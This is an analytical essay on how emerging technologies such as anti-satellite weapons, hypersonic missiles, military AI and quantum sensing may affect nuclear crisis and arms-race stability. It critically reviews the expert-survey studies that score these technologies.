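| Quality of information | Faulty or manipulated data make an attack look imminent | Clear intelligence shows that the rival is not preparing one |
| Time to decide | Fast or stealthy weapons leave leaders only minutes | Earlier detection gives them longer |
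| Ambiguity about payload or target | Nobody can tell whether an incoming missile is nuclear, or where it will land | Weapons that are recognisably non-nuclear let leaders respond without seeming to start a nuclear war |
| Mixing of nuclear and conventional systems | A strike meant to win a conventional battle also damages nuclear forces | Separate systems let a state fight without touching the rival's nuclear forces |

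Disarming strikes and damage to command mainly change C1 and C2, while the other four channels mostly change p. One device can do both. For example, a radar satellite that shows a rival's missiles are still in their garrisons lowers p, but it may also help target those missiles and so lower C1.

A disarming strike may tempt an attacker more if it doesn't need nuclear weapons, though whether anyone can find and destroy a modern nuclear force is a separate question. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a set of essays on emerging technologies, describe an attacker who calculates that the victim would hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with a nuclear one. For that attacker, C1 is low even if some of the victim's weapons survive. Likely victims can see this too, and may respond by planning to launch on warning or by giving field commanders advance authority to fire. Both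 measures protect the ability to retaliate but increase the risk of launching by mistake.

Command is a weak point partly because strategists have paid it less attention than the weapons. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, notes that much of the literature assumes a secure second strike is easy to obtain, which is wrong if the command system is vulnerable. Improving the system can also create a weakness. Chrzanowski warned in 1991 that if a retaliatory force came to rely on a few intelligence and data centres, those centres would invite a first strike. His warning applies well to a military that runs its targeting through a handful of AI data centres.

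Better information usually helps, but a warning system can still mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or raise a false alarm over a real seagull. Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that, for a given amount spent, reducing one of these errors generally increases the other. New sensors can reduce both, for outsiders as well as for the governments that own them. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* argues that satellite images can help outsiders check Russia's nuclear threats against what its forces are doing. But better sensors may not help much if threats also become faster, because people under time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts, as Trinkunas and Lin note.

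### Entanglement and inadvertent escalation

Mixing nuclear and conventional systems could produce a nuclear crisis that neither side wanted. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state takes an action that it did not expect its opponent to see as crossing a threshold. Atlantic Council (2021) counts the political scientist Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) among the most important works on the subject. Researchers now often call the problem "entanglement", a term the Carnegie Endowment uses for missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems.

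An American early-warning satellite, for example, can detect both nuclear missiles heading for the United States and conventional missiles fired at American ships and bases in the western Pacific. In a war over Taiwan, China would have a sound conventional reason to disable the satellite, because it would be helping the United States intercept Chinese missiles. But American leaders would know only that they had lost part of their warning of a nuclear attack during a war with a nuclear-armed state.

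Acton (2018), in *Escalation through Entanglement*, distinguishes three ways in which such a strike could lead to nuclear use.

- **Crisis instability:** the victim fears that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate, so it considers using nuclear weapons while it can. In the model, C2 has risen.
- **Misinterpreted warning:** the victim takes the attack as a sign that the other side is preparing to use nuclear weapons. This raises p, even if the victim's own forces are quite safe.
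- **The damage-limitation window:** the victim thinks nuclear war may be coming, and fears that further losses to its sensors and command systems will soon leave it unable to destroy or intercept the enemy's weapons. It could still limit the damage if it acted now, so waiting looks more expensive.

The last two do not require a vulnerable arsenal, so even a state with plenty of submarines at sea can face them. In a policy brief, Acton (2018) judges that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on entangled targets in a conventional war. Some Chinese missile bases oversee both nuclear and non-nuclear brigades, so an American attack meant to stop conventional missiles could also hit the communications of nuclear ones.

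### The case that politics comes first

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, thinks this reasoning overstates the role of technology. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021), he argues that "use it or lose it" is a false dilemma, because a state that fears a disarming strike has many options besides suffering one or launching one. He says the theory assumes that the state will deliberately choose the riskiest and most damaging option.

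Kroenig also doubts that an even balance of power is safer than a lopsided one. In the bargaining theory of war, states fight when they disagree about who would win, and they are most likely to disagree when they are nearly equal in strength. He cites statistical evidence that uneven balances are associated with peace, and infers that clear nuclear superiority may be more stable than parity.

Kroenig's main objection is that analysts treat states as interchangeable when they should be writing about the United States, Russia and China. He argues that the United States and its allies are broadly satisfied with the international order and would use new weapons to defend it, while Russia and China want to change it and might use them to seize territory. By his count of one dataset, Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. On this view,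 a technology can endanger nuclear stability even if it has no direct connection to nuclear weapons. For example, if better drones persuaded Beijing that it could take Taiwan quickly, the nuclear danger would come from the war that followed. He concludes that Western governments should keep their technological lead and deny such technology to Russia and China.

Caitlin Talmadge's *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019) examined three Cold War cases and found little support for the idea that technology is an independent, primary cause of escalation that would not otherwise have occurred. Technology worked more like an intermediate step between what leaders wanted and what they risked. In a talk, *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Talmadge gave the preliminary finding that where new technology and escalation were linked, policymakers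 had usually created the link deliberately. NATO's short-range nuclear weapons in West Germany illustrate this. They were close to the likely front, so a Soviet invasion would quickly have forced NATO to choose between firing them and losing them, and that prospect was part of the deterrent.

A milder scepticism holds that technology matters but has no fixed effect. Missiles with multiple warheads are tempting targets in known silos, but not on a submarine that nobody can find. A technology can also be stabilising in peacetime and destabilising once a war starts. *Products of patrons and producers* criticises analysts for treating the strategic effects of a technology as settled in advance, when those effects depend partly on the long process of developing it.

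### The replies

In a chapter available from the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Acton accepts that nuclear use is probably less likely on any given day than it was during the Cold War, but argues that the risk is growing because of changes in politics, doctrine and technology.

The threshold model may help explain why the effects of technology and politics are hard to separate. Suppose a technology lowers C1 from 80 to 65 while C2 stays at 100. In peacetime, with W at 0, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.65, which hardly matters if p is 0.05. For a state that is losing a conventional war, with W at 60, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.125. The same technology therefore does far more harm when states are already in conflict. Kroenig is right that rivals with no political dispute have little to fear from each other's weapons, but the rivals considered here do have disputes.

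His point about the false dilemma works well against the cruder versions of the theory. It is less convincing against launch-on-warning plans or advance authority to fire, because a government can adopt these without wanting to start a war and later find that they have narrowed its choices. Davis's fatalistic leader has also stopped looking for other options.

The argument from superiority is weaker. The bargaining theory is about uncertainty over who would win, and two states that can each destroy the other have little such uncertainty. Washington's view of itself as satisfied with the existing order also adds little support, because China's and Russia's fears determine whether they would strike first, even if those fears are mistaken. Acton reports that both countries have long worried about an American nuclear first strike, and increasingly worry that they could not deter a non-nuclear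 one.

Talmadge's evidence is harder to rebut because it comes from cases rather than deduction. But there are only three cases, and none ended in nuclear war. Deliberate design also seems a poor explanation for some of today's entanglement. Using one satellite for two kinds of warning saves money, so officials could approve it without wanting escalation. Even where leaders created the risk on purpose, their successors would have to manage it in a crisis.

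The war in Ukraine gives the sceptics some support. Trinkunas and Lin note that cyberattacks, hypersonic missiles and satellite intelligence have not led to nuclear escalation so far, although the Biden administration seriously feared Russian nuclear use in the autumn of 2022. Ukrainian drones have also hit early-warning radars and long-range bombers inside Russia, the kind of targets that worry Acton. But the war is only a partial test. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to interpret the loss of a radar as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. It might have interpreted the same loss very differently if American missiles had caused it.

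### What evidence would separate the views

The best evidence would come from pairs of rivals whose political relations stayed much the same while a new technology arrived. If they then moved to launch on warning, dispersed their forces or loosened control over launch, the technology was part of the cause. If such changes followed political quarrels, regardless of when new weapons arrived, the sceptics would have the better case. China's build-up is the nearest thing to a current test. If Zhang is right that Beijing acted mainly out of fear of American weapons and missile defences, then technology in the hands of a supposedly satisfied power has not reinforced stability as Kroenig expected. But relations between China and the United States worsened over the same years, and a larger arsenal does not by itself show a greater readiness to strike first.

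Researchers could test Talmadge's claim more directly with government archives. Records of why officials bought a system would show whether they meant it to raise the risk of escalation, and records of crises would show whether leaders worried about losing their forces or mainly about the stakes of the dispute. Some of these records are open for the Cold War, but most of those on the satellites and missiles that Acton writes about will stay closed for decades. War games can fill part of the gap by varying either the weapons or the dispute while keeping the other the same, though players know that a first strike in a game has no real consequences.

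## How do researchers score a technology's effect on stability?

Most records that could show how technology shaped leaders' decisions are closed, so researchers comparing many technologies usually ask experts to score them. Favaro and colleagues, at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) in Hamburg, built the most comprehensive scoring scheme. They asked 30 experts 54 questions about each of twelve technologies, using a method that RAND had designed for transport agencies.

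### A method borrowed from transport

*Expediting Future Technologies for Enhancing Transportation System Performance* (Popper, Kalra and colleagues, 2013) presented the Systematic Technology Reconnaissance, Evaluation and Adoption Methodology, or STREAM. It has five steps, in which an agency states the job it wants to do better and how it will measure success, lists technologies that might help, describes the effects, costs and obstacles of each, compares them, and decides what to do. The main worked example is the inspection of bridge decks. The National Academies' *Strategic Issues Facing Transportation, Volume 3* (2013), which sets out the steps in full, advises against pushing experts towards agreement too early, because their disagreement is useful information.

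Favaro and colleagues kept the expert scoring but made little use of the parts on cost and adoption. They wanted numbers as well as written comments because words such as "likely" can hide large differences between experts. Their scores are also much harder to check. An agency that buys a scanner can find out within a few years whether its inspectors miss fewer cracks, but nobody can directly observe how much a missile reduced crisis stability.

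### The 54 questions

Fifteen of the questions concern maturity. For nine of them, experts scored each technology's readiness in the United States, Russia and China for 2021, 2030 and 2040, on a scale from 1 (scientists have observed the basic principles) to 9 (a system has been proven in operation). For the other six, they listed in writing the main barriers and drivers in each country.

Experts answered the other 39 questions, which concern impact, on a scale from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent"). Thirty-two of these come in pairs, with one question about how much the technology could improve something and the other about how much it could make the same thing worse. Favaro and colleagues paired them because one technology can do both, depending on how it is used. The questions on arms races and crises cover those between the United States and either Russia or China, while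 the questions on humanitarian principles cover any state or armed group.

| Heading | Paired questions: how far could the technology help, and how far could it harm? | Unpaired questions |
|---|---|---|
| Arms-race stability (11 questions) | Regional stability in Europe and East Asia if other countries acquire it; US-Russian arms control agreements; multilateral non-proliferation agreements; verification and monitoring | How much real or perceived advantage could it give the United States over Russia? Over China? How much could it change US military spending priorities? |
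| Crisis stability (10 questions) | Nuclear command and control; the availability and quality of information; time to decide; situational awareness | How far could it deliver or enable a disarming strike? How far could it alter a decision-maker's physical, mental or emotional abilities? |
| Humanitarian principles (18 questions) | Distinction; proportionality; precaution; other dangers to protected people; human control over targeting; accountability for misuse and accidents; identifying who carried out an attack; the political cost of going to war | How far could it challenge existing treaties? How far could it harm combatants in ways now considered inhumane? |

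The crisis questions cover four of the six ways technology can affect a decision to strike first: disarming strikes, information, time and damage to command. They leave out ambiguity about a missile's payload and the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems, although experts could mention these in their comments. A technology's score also doesn't directly improve if it makes nuclear weapons harder to destroy.

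The arms-race questions fit their heading less well, because none of the eleven is directly about whether a technology would give a state a reason to enlarge or improve its nuclear forces. The questions on military advantage and spending also cover only the United States, although an arms race depends just as much on what US rivals spend.

### From paired scores to a net result

Suppose experts score a new network of tracking satellites for its effect on crisis stability. These averages are invented.

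| Criterion | Strengthens | Weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Information | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Time to decide | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Situational awareness | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The strengthening average is 0.5 higher, so the satellites count as strengthening crisis stability. A gap of 0.05 or 2 would give them the same label.

Favaro and colleagues describe the net effect as the difference between the average strengthening and average weakening scores, which leaves it unclear how they counted the seven unpaired questions. If they left these questions out, their net result for crisis stability ignores disarming strikes. If they counted them as weakening, irrelevant questions can distort the result. Suppose the satellites are very good at finding mobile missiles, so experts give them 4.5 for enabling a disarming strike. Experts also give them 0 for altering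 a decision-maker's abilities, because satellites don't affect the brain, and that 0 lowers the average weakening score.

| Treatment of the unpaired questions | Strengthens | Weakens | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both out | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Count only the disarming-strike question | 3.0 | 2.9 | +0.1 |
| Count both | 3.0 | 2.4 | +0.6 |
| Count both, and compare totals instead of averages | 12.0 | 14.5 | −2.5 |

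Counting both questions makes the satellites look more stabilising than leaving both out, because the irrelevant zero lowers the weakening average by more than the disarming-strike score raises it. Comparing totals instead of averages reverses the result, but it unfairly tilts the comparison toward weakening, which then has six questions while strengthening has only four.

The choice could matter most for arms races, where three of the eleven questions are unpaired and all three are about how much the technology matters to the American military. If those answers count as weakening stability, a technology will score worse just because the Pentagon finds it useful.

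Subtraction also loses information. A technology that scores 4 on both sides has a net score of 0, and so does one that scores 0.5 on both, although the first could transform a crisis. *Prioritization of Emerging Technologies as Impacting the Field of International Nuclear Safeguards* (Moussa, Solodov and Horowitz, 2021) avoids this problem by plotting benefits and dangers on separate axes. The paper is about the inspections that check whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material.

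Moussa and his colleagues have experts judge both how likely a scenario is and how much it would matter. In their sample analysis, software that spots suspicious activity in video from a nuclear plant is "probable" and would have a "major" benefit, which gives it a score of 9. Experts answering the IFSH questions rate only how far a technology "could" have an effect, so one may give a 4 to a moderate effect that is almost certain, while another gives a 4 to a disaster that will probably never happen.

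### Sorting the technologies into clusters

Favaro and colleagues also wanted to find technologies with similar effects, even if they had nothing in common technically. They used k-means clustering, an algorithm that treats each technology as a point whose coordinates are its scores. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm starts with that many centres in random positions. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

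Suppose four technologies score 1, 2, 4 and 5 on a single question, and the centres of two clusters start at 1 and 2. The technology at 1 joins the first cluster and the other three join the second, whose centre moves to their average, 3.67. The technology at 2 is now nearer to the first centre, so it switches clusters. The centres then move to 1.5 and 4.5 and stay there, with 1 and 2 in the first cluster and 4 and 5 in the second.

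The algorithm will produce clusters even when the data has no natural groups, so Favaro and colleagues checked the clusters with two scores. The silhouette score compares a point's distance from the rest of its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster, and runs from −1 to 1. The Calinski-Harabasz score compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them, and has no upper limit. On both, a higher score means the clusters are more distinct. The four-technology example has a silhouette score of 0.66 and a Calinski-Harabasz score of 18.

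Favaro and colleagues report a silhouette score below 0.5 and a Calinski-Harabasz score just over 12 for their five clusters. They consider the clusters reasonably compact and separate, while noting that neither measure has an agreed threshold. Their assessment seems generous, because a silhouette score below 0.5 could be 0.45 or 0.1, and at 0.1 the clusters would hardly be separate.

The Calinski-Harabasz score is hard to interpret in isolation. Twelve technologies spaced evenly along a line, with no clusters, would score about 44 if an analyst cut them into five groups. Scores tend to be much lower when each technology has many coordinates, so a score of 12 isn't necessarily bad. Favaro and colleagues used the measure to compare different numbers of clusters and found that five fit reasonably well. A more convincing test would be to shuffle each question's scores among the technologies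 many times and count how often equally neat clusters appear by chance.

The technologies are also hard to compare because each of the twelve has 48 scores. With so many coordinates and so few points, the points tend to end up at similar distances from each other, so calling one the nearest means little. Favaro and colleagues checked for this by measuring the distance between every pair of technologies. The distances clustered around two values instead of one, which suggests that some technologies really are closer to each other than to the rest. The check is reasonable, though twelve technologies make only 66 pairs.

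The 48 scores appear to include the nine for maturity, since there are only 39 impact questions. This is an inference from the numbers, though, and Favaro and colleagues describe the clusters as groups of technologies with similar impact. If the inference is right, two technologies could share a cluster partly because experts expect them to be ready at the same time. Maturity scores also run from 1 to 9, so they would have extra influence on the clusters unless someone rescaled them.

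Humanitarian principles account for 18 of the 39 impact questions, so they influence the clusters more than either kind of stability does. "Information" and "situational awareness" sound much the same, so a technology that helps with one will probably get credit for both, although Favaro and colleagues say they took care to make the questions independent.

### The panel and its gaps

All 30 experts came from Western Europe and North America, and more than three-quarters had worked in the field for at least ten years. Favaro and colleagues found them through their own professional networks and paid them a fee. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of Russian and Chinese experts is a problem, and present the study as a first step that others can extend. They also say that many of the effects the panel considered positive would strengthen the United States or its allies.

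Using a Western panel is worse than an ordinary sampling problem because its members can only guess at what Chinese and Russian leaders fear. They may also find an American lead reassuring when Chinese leaders see it as the threat.

The experts returned their scores by November 2021, three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a year before the release of ChatGPT. They were also working during a pandemic. People tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Favaro and colleagues suggest that this tendency may have affected the scores for synthetic biology, although they call this speculation.

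They also mention anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a given reference point. The questionnaire's last date was 2040, which may help explain why the experts expected every technology to be ready by then. They respond to both criticisms by saying that they set out to record expert opinion, biases included, and that little other public data exists. This justifies doing the survey, but not treating the scores as reliable forecasts.

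Favaro and colleagues looked for experts who felt able to score at least five of the twelve technologies, and told them to skip any question that seemed irrelevant. They filled in the missing scores before the analysis, and the effect depends on what values they used. If ten of 14 experts skip a question and the other four give it an average score of 3, filling the gaps with that average leaves the result at 3. Filling them with zeros, which is arguably what "irrelevant" means, lowers it to 0.9.

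The number of people behind each score also seems to be small. Favaro and colleagues report about 8,000 data points, and an expert who scored every technology would have supplied 576, which implies roughly 14 raters per technology. This is another inference, and the true number is lower if the 8,000 include filled-in values. With 14 raters and a standard deviation of 1.2, the average score on a single question would have a margin of error of about ±0.6. Different people also scored different technologies, so lasers and hypersonic missiles may have received different scores partly because one group of specialists was more optimistic than the other.

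### Other ways of scoring

An earlier exercise at King's College London dealt only with crises but had about twice as many respondents. For *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, Favaro (2021) asked 61 people up to 14 questions about each technology they scored, from a list of ten. The questions concerned a crisis between Britain and another nuclear-armed state. Respondents scored 3.8 technologies each on average, so each technology had an average of about 23 raters. Some questions covered impact, including disarming strikes, command systems, decision time, misinformation and the availability of defences. The others covered feasibility, meaning how far money, training, regulation, law and technical problems might hold the technology back in Britain.

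Favaro converted the answers to common scales, reversed some so that a high impact score always meant more danger, and weighted every question in the averages equally. A low impact score can therefore mean either that a technology hardly matters or that it calms a crisis. The IFSH pairs avoid this ambiguity. Favaro's feasibility scores also leave out Britain's adversaries, whose weapons would presumably worry British leaders more than Britain's own. Favaro acknowledges this, and also that scoring technologies one at a time misses their possible combined effects.

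The choice of technologies also affects the scores. Favaro drew up the King's College list partly from Acton's categories of non-nuclear technology that make crises more dangerous, so it was weighted towards destabilising technologies before scoring began. Some critics object that "emerging technologies" is too vague. Favaro (2021), in *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability*, replies that the term describes a community of experts and a body of literature more than a fixed group of technologies. This means that such lists tend to reflect what the community already worries about.

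Ellison and colleagues, at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), organised their survey by military task. They asked 25 experts to rate hypersonic missiles, cyber, directed energy, space technology and AI from 1 to 5 for their effect on stability through tasks of three kinds:

- attacking, either to disarm an opponent or to defeat it by surprise
- disrupting an opponent's command by interfering with its targeting, deceiving its sensors or cutting its communications
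- protecting a second strike by hiding weapons, defending them or delegating the authority to launch

This is useful because it ties each score to a mechanism, so AI can get separate scores for helping an attacker and helping a defender. The panel was also more varied, with members from South Asia, East Asia and South Africa as well as Europe and North America.

Ellison and colleagues report only the percentage of experts who gave each technology a 4 or 5. A technology that half the panel rates 5 and half rates 1 gets 50 percent, while one that everyone rates 3 gets 0 percent, although both average 3. They also describe the exercise as both ranking and scoring. If the experts ranked the five technologies, each had to give one a 4 and another a 5, so the percentages would average 40 even if the experts thought none of the technologies mattered much.

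A simpler method is to add several scores together. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic upheaval, overhyped, or something in between* adds scores for how much a technology improves military capability, how hard it is to counter, and how much it would accelerate crisis instability. A technology can therefore rank high mainly because it is useful and hard to counter.

### How accurate are expert forecasts?

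All these schemes depend on expert judgment, which has been more accurate on some subjects than others. Favaro and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts were fairly accurate overall, but less so for technologies that gather and process information than for those with mainly physical effects. Michael O'Hanlon predicted in 2000 that only two of 29 areas of technology, computer hardware and software, would bring revolutionary change by 2020. In 2018 he reviewed his own estimates and judged most of them correct.

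In 2015, Stuart Armstrong and a co-author examined 95 predictions about AI timelines and found that the experts contradicted each other and did no better than non-experts. Philip Tetlock found that experts' political predictions were about as accurate as random guesses, and that hesitant experts were right more often than confident ones. Favaro and colleagues cite this as one reason they did not ask experts how confident they were. It seems a better reason to ask, since they could then have given the hesitant experts more weight.

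The IFSH scores for the readiness of hardware such as lasers and hypersonic missiles are therefore probably the most reliable. Half of the twelve technologies are uses of AI or quantum technology, and most of these deal with information, so their readiness scores deserve less trust. The stability scores deserve the least because they depend on how governments will react, which is close to what Tetlock tested. In 2030, researchers will be able to compare the readiness forecasts with what armies have in service, but no event could prove that a crisis-stability score should have been 2 instead of 3.

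## What did the expert scores show, and do surveys agree?

Favaro and colleagues combined the 30 experts' scores for the three outcomes and found that all twelve technologies had a negative net impact. The experts scored six of the technologies as weakening all three outcomes.

| Technology | Arms-race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for C4ISR | Strengthens | Strengthens | Weakens |
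| AI for weapons and effects | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| AI for cyber operations | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| AI for information warfare | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Quantum for hardening and exploiting systems | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Quantum for C4ISR | Weakens | Strengthens | Strengthens |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Hypersonic weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
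| Directed-energy weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Physical human enhancement | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Cognitive human enhancement | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Synthetic biology | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |

The technologies split evenly on crisis stability, while there was only one favourable result for each of the other two outcomes. AI for C4ISR did best on stability because the experts thought it could give commanders a clearer picture and help allies share information, which would make inadvertent escalation less likely. But its strengthening and weakening scores were close on all three outcomes, so the panel saw it as nearly neutral. The experts said its effect in a crisis would depend on who had it and whether it worked as promised.

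### Why four technologies worried the panel most in a crisis

Anti-satellite weapons had the largest gap between weakening and strengthening scores. The experts feared that a state might destroy early-warning satellites to hide an attack, so losing a satellite in a crisis could provoke a conventional or nuclear response. Each side might also see an advantage in hitting the other's satellites first. The experts thought China and Russia had more to gain from these weapons because the United States relies most heavily on space. They were less sure that the weapons could disarm an opponent, because no nuclear-armed state depends entirely on satellites to control its forces.

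The experts worried more about how AI-driven information warfare would affect people than about how it would affect command systems. A fake video of a president ordering a nuclear launch would have to get past several checks. But months of false information could leave a leader's advisers disagreeing about which reports to trust, while a frightened public pressed for quick action. The technology could also damage arms control even if it fooled no inspectors, because governments may doubt evidence simply because they know it could be forged.

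The panel thought hypersonic weapons were well suited to destroying command posts deep inside a country. They also leave little warning time, and the defender may not know where they will land or whether they carry nuclear warheads. Yet some panelists questioned whether these weapons offer much that existing missiles don't, and Favaro and colleagues suspect that hype explains part of the poor score.

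Directed-energy weapons could blind sensors, cut communications, or shoot down the few missiles a victim had left after a first strike. One expert suggested that a threat to Russia's warning systems might lead Moscow to automate more of its nuclear command.

The ranking for arms races was slightly different, with anti-satellite weapons again among the worst, this time alongside the three uses of AI other than C4ISR. Synthetic biology was worst for humanitarian principles by a wide margin, mainly because nobody can prevent a contagious disease from spreading to civilians.

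### Quantum technology

Quantum technology exploits the behaviour of very small things, such as single atoms and particles of light. Its best-known military use would be a computer able to break the encryption that protects most data today. A state can steal encrypted files now and read them once it has such a computer. The experts worried that decrypting stolen weapon designs could help nuclear weapons spread. Decrypted files might also reveal that a state without nuclear weapons had once broken its treaty promises, which would cause a political crisis.

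Stronger encryption has mixed effects too. It would protect the links between leaders and their nuclear forces, but shut out foreign spies, whose reports can reassure their own governments that no attack is coming.

Quantum C4ISR mostly means better sensors and faster analysis. The panel thought it would give leaders more information, make them more confident in that information, and help attackers spare civilians by providing clearer, more timely pictures of a target area. Quantum sensors might also help arms inspectors detect nuclear material from further away.

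The experts' other comments cast doubt on the favourable crisis score. They said quantum imaging could expose nuclear-armed submarines, especially in the Arctic, and that quantum sensors could guide strikes on nuclear forces when GPS was unavailable. Both would threaten second-strike capability. They also warned that if only one side could disrupt the other's nuclear command, the vulnerable side might have a reason to use its weapons first. Quantum C4ISR therefore looks stabilising only if it helps states understand each other's actions more than it helps them find each other's weapons.

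### Human enhancement

The panel expected both physical and cognitive enhancement to be useful in a crisis by keeping officers and leaders alert and helping them process information under pressure. But it thought enhanced people might overestimate their own judgment, and that someone receiving large amounts of data through a brain implant might rely too much on the computer's conclusions. Hackers could interfere with any implant connected to a network.

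There is also no agreement on what to enhance. Militaries don't know whether a leader in a nuclear crisis would most need faster reasoning, more emotional intelligence or a cool head.

Some experts feared that competition over cognitive enhancement would encourage reckless experiments on people. Other states would struggle to detect the results, so limits would be hard to verify. But one expert thought cognitive enhancement was the most likely of the twelve technologies to be banned universally. Enhancement could make soldiers more careful or more aggressive. It also raises questions about how to treat enhanced prisoners of war and who is to blame if a soldier with a hacked implant commits a crime.

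### Do unlike technologies have like effects?

The clustering algorithm sorted the technologies into five groups. The ratings below are for expected harm, so "high" is bad.

| Cluster | Technologies | Arms-race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic and non-kinetic warfare | AI for information warfare, anti-satellite, directed-energy and hypersonic weapons | Mid to high | High | Mid |
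| Militarised AI | AI for cyber operations, weapons and C4ISR | Low to high | Mid | Low to mid |
| Human enhancement | Physical and cognitive enhancement | Low | Mid | Mid to high |
| Militarised quantum | Both uses of quantum technology | Low to mid | Low | Low |
| Weaponised biotechnology | Synthetic biology | Mid | Low to mid | High |

Favaro and colleagues call the first cluster their most striking result because it groups lasers, missiles and fake videos, which have little in common technically. They conclude that governments may need to limit effects, such as attacks on nuclear command, instead of regulating one technology at a time.

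The recommendation is sensible, but the clusters give it only modest support. Before the survey, Favaro and colleagues had sorted the twelve technologies into four categories: AI, quantum, biotechnology and human enhancement, and "projectiles, propulsions, and platforms". The algorithm largely reproduced these categories, but it grouped AI for information warfare with the three weapons in the last category and separated synthetic biology from human enhancement. The finding that dissimilar technologies have similar effects therefore depends heavily on AI for information warfare.

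The AI cluster also includes the technology with the best stability results and two that weakened stability on every measure, so a government would be mistaken to treat them all alike.

### When "strengthens" means very little

The table lists synthetic biology as strengthening crisis stability, but the experts said in their comments that they did not expect it to have a significant effect. The label could have come from a trivial difference between two low scores. Someone who read only the table might conclude that 30 experts expected synthetic biology to make a nuclear crisis more stable.

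The labels can also be misleading. Physical enhancement is labelled as weakening arms-race stability, but the experts had no strong opinion on it. AI for C4ISR is labelled as strengthening arms-race stability, although the experts predicted in their comments that Russia and China will compete harder to catch up with a perceived American lead.

The two tables also seem inconsistent on human enhancement, which strengthens crisis stability in the first but does moderate harm to it in the second. The unpaired question about altering a decision-maker's abilities may explain the difference. Brain implants would naturally score high on that question, which could raise the harm rating without affecting a comparison of the paired questions.

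The evidence that anti-satellite weapons and AI for information warfare are bad for crisis stability is stronger, since the expert scores, comments and clusters all support that conclusion.

### What other surveys found

Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, asked different questions but reached a similar overall view. Their paper, *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021), drew on a survey of 85 experts and interviews with 14 decision-makers. They concluded that emerging technologies increase nuclear risk but also create new opportunities for disarmament.

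They had presented findings at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation in October 2020. According to the centre's summary, *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, the vast majority of respondents considered AI, cyber and hypersonic weapons all destabilising, and hypersonic weapons were rated the most disruptive. Respondents did not expect the new weapons to replace nuclear ones, which are far more destructive. The summary puts the number of experts surveyed at 427, five times the number in the article. That may be the number invited, in which case about one in five replied.

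In the 2025 survey by Ellison and colleagues at HCSS, experts scored each technology for each task. The table shows the percentage who gave a score of 4 or 5.

| Task | Hypersonic | Cyber | Directed energy | Space | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming first strike | 68 | 24 | 14 | 62 | 24 |
| Surprise attack aimed at quick defeat | 56 | 14 | 9 | 47 | 19 |
| Disrupting targeting and analysis | 16 | 52 | 5 | 81 | 66 |
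| Deceiving sensors | 4 | 52 | 19 | 38 | 52 |
| Disrupting communications | 24 | 81 | 38 | 85 | 42 |
| Delegating launch authority | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 42 |
| Concealing weapons | 4 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 28 |
| Protecting weapons | 20 | 23 | 33 | 47 | 19 |

The experts apparently did not have to rank the five technologies against each other. A strict ranking would make every row add up to about 200, but the totals run from 80 to 270. AI's 24 percent for a first strike therefore seems to reflect the experts' view of AI itself rather than a forced ranking. Ellison and colleagues say this is because AI, like cyber, mostly supports an attack that other weapons have to carry out.

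The panel was small, though. The percentages are consistent with 25 answers on hypersonic weapons and 21 on each of the other technologies. If so, the 24 percent for AI represents five people, and the 62 percent for space represents thirteen.

The figures also measure the size of an effect but not its direction. An expert who gave space technology a 5 for concealing weapons may have thought it would make second-strike forces more secure. No technology reached 50 percent on any of the three defensive tasks, so the experts saw more potential for these technologies to threaten a nuclear force than to protect one.

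The two panels agree that hypersonic weapons and threats to satellites matter a great deal. They differ on directed energy, which was among the IFSH panel's four worst technologies for crisis stability but came last or joint last on four of the eight HCSS tasks. Different time frames may explain this. Favaro and colleagues asked what a technology could do over the next two decades, while Ellison and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the weapons still being immature.

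The two groups also differ on why hypersonic weapons are dangerous. The IFSH experts stressed attacks on nuclear command, but only 24 percent of the HCSS panel gave hypersonic weapons a high score for disrupting communications. That panel was mostly concerned that the weapons could destroy the nuclear forces themselves.

The HCSS panel included Asian experts, but the published table combines all the regions, so it can't show whether Asian experts fear the same things as Europeans and Americans. Ellison and colleagues found shared concern about these technologies in Chinese publications. This is weaker evidence than a survey because it doesn't show which technologies worry Chinese experts most.

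### Are these studies alarmist?

Jamie Withorne, an arms control researcher, thinks the fears are probably exaggerated. In Inkstick's *When Emerging Technology and Nuclear Weapons Collide*, Withorne uses the IFSH study as an example of a feedback loop, in which cautious experts read alarming literature, give alarming answers, and so add to it. Someone who has only read about a technology as a problem is likely to see it as one. Withorne adds that enthusiasts can be biased in the same way, and that people who mention benefits often get called naive.

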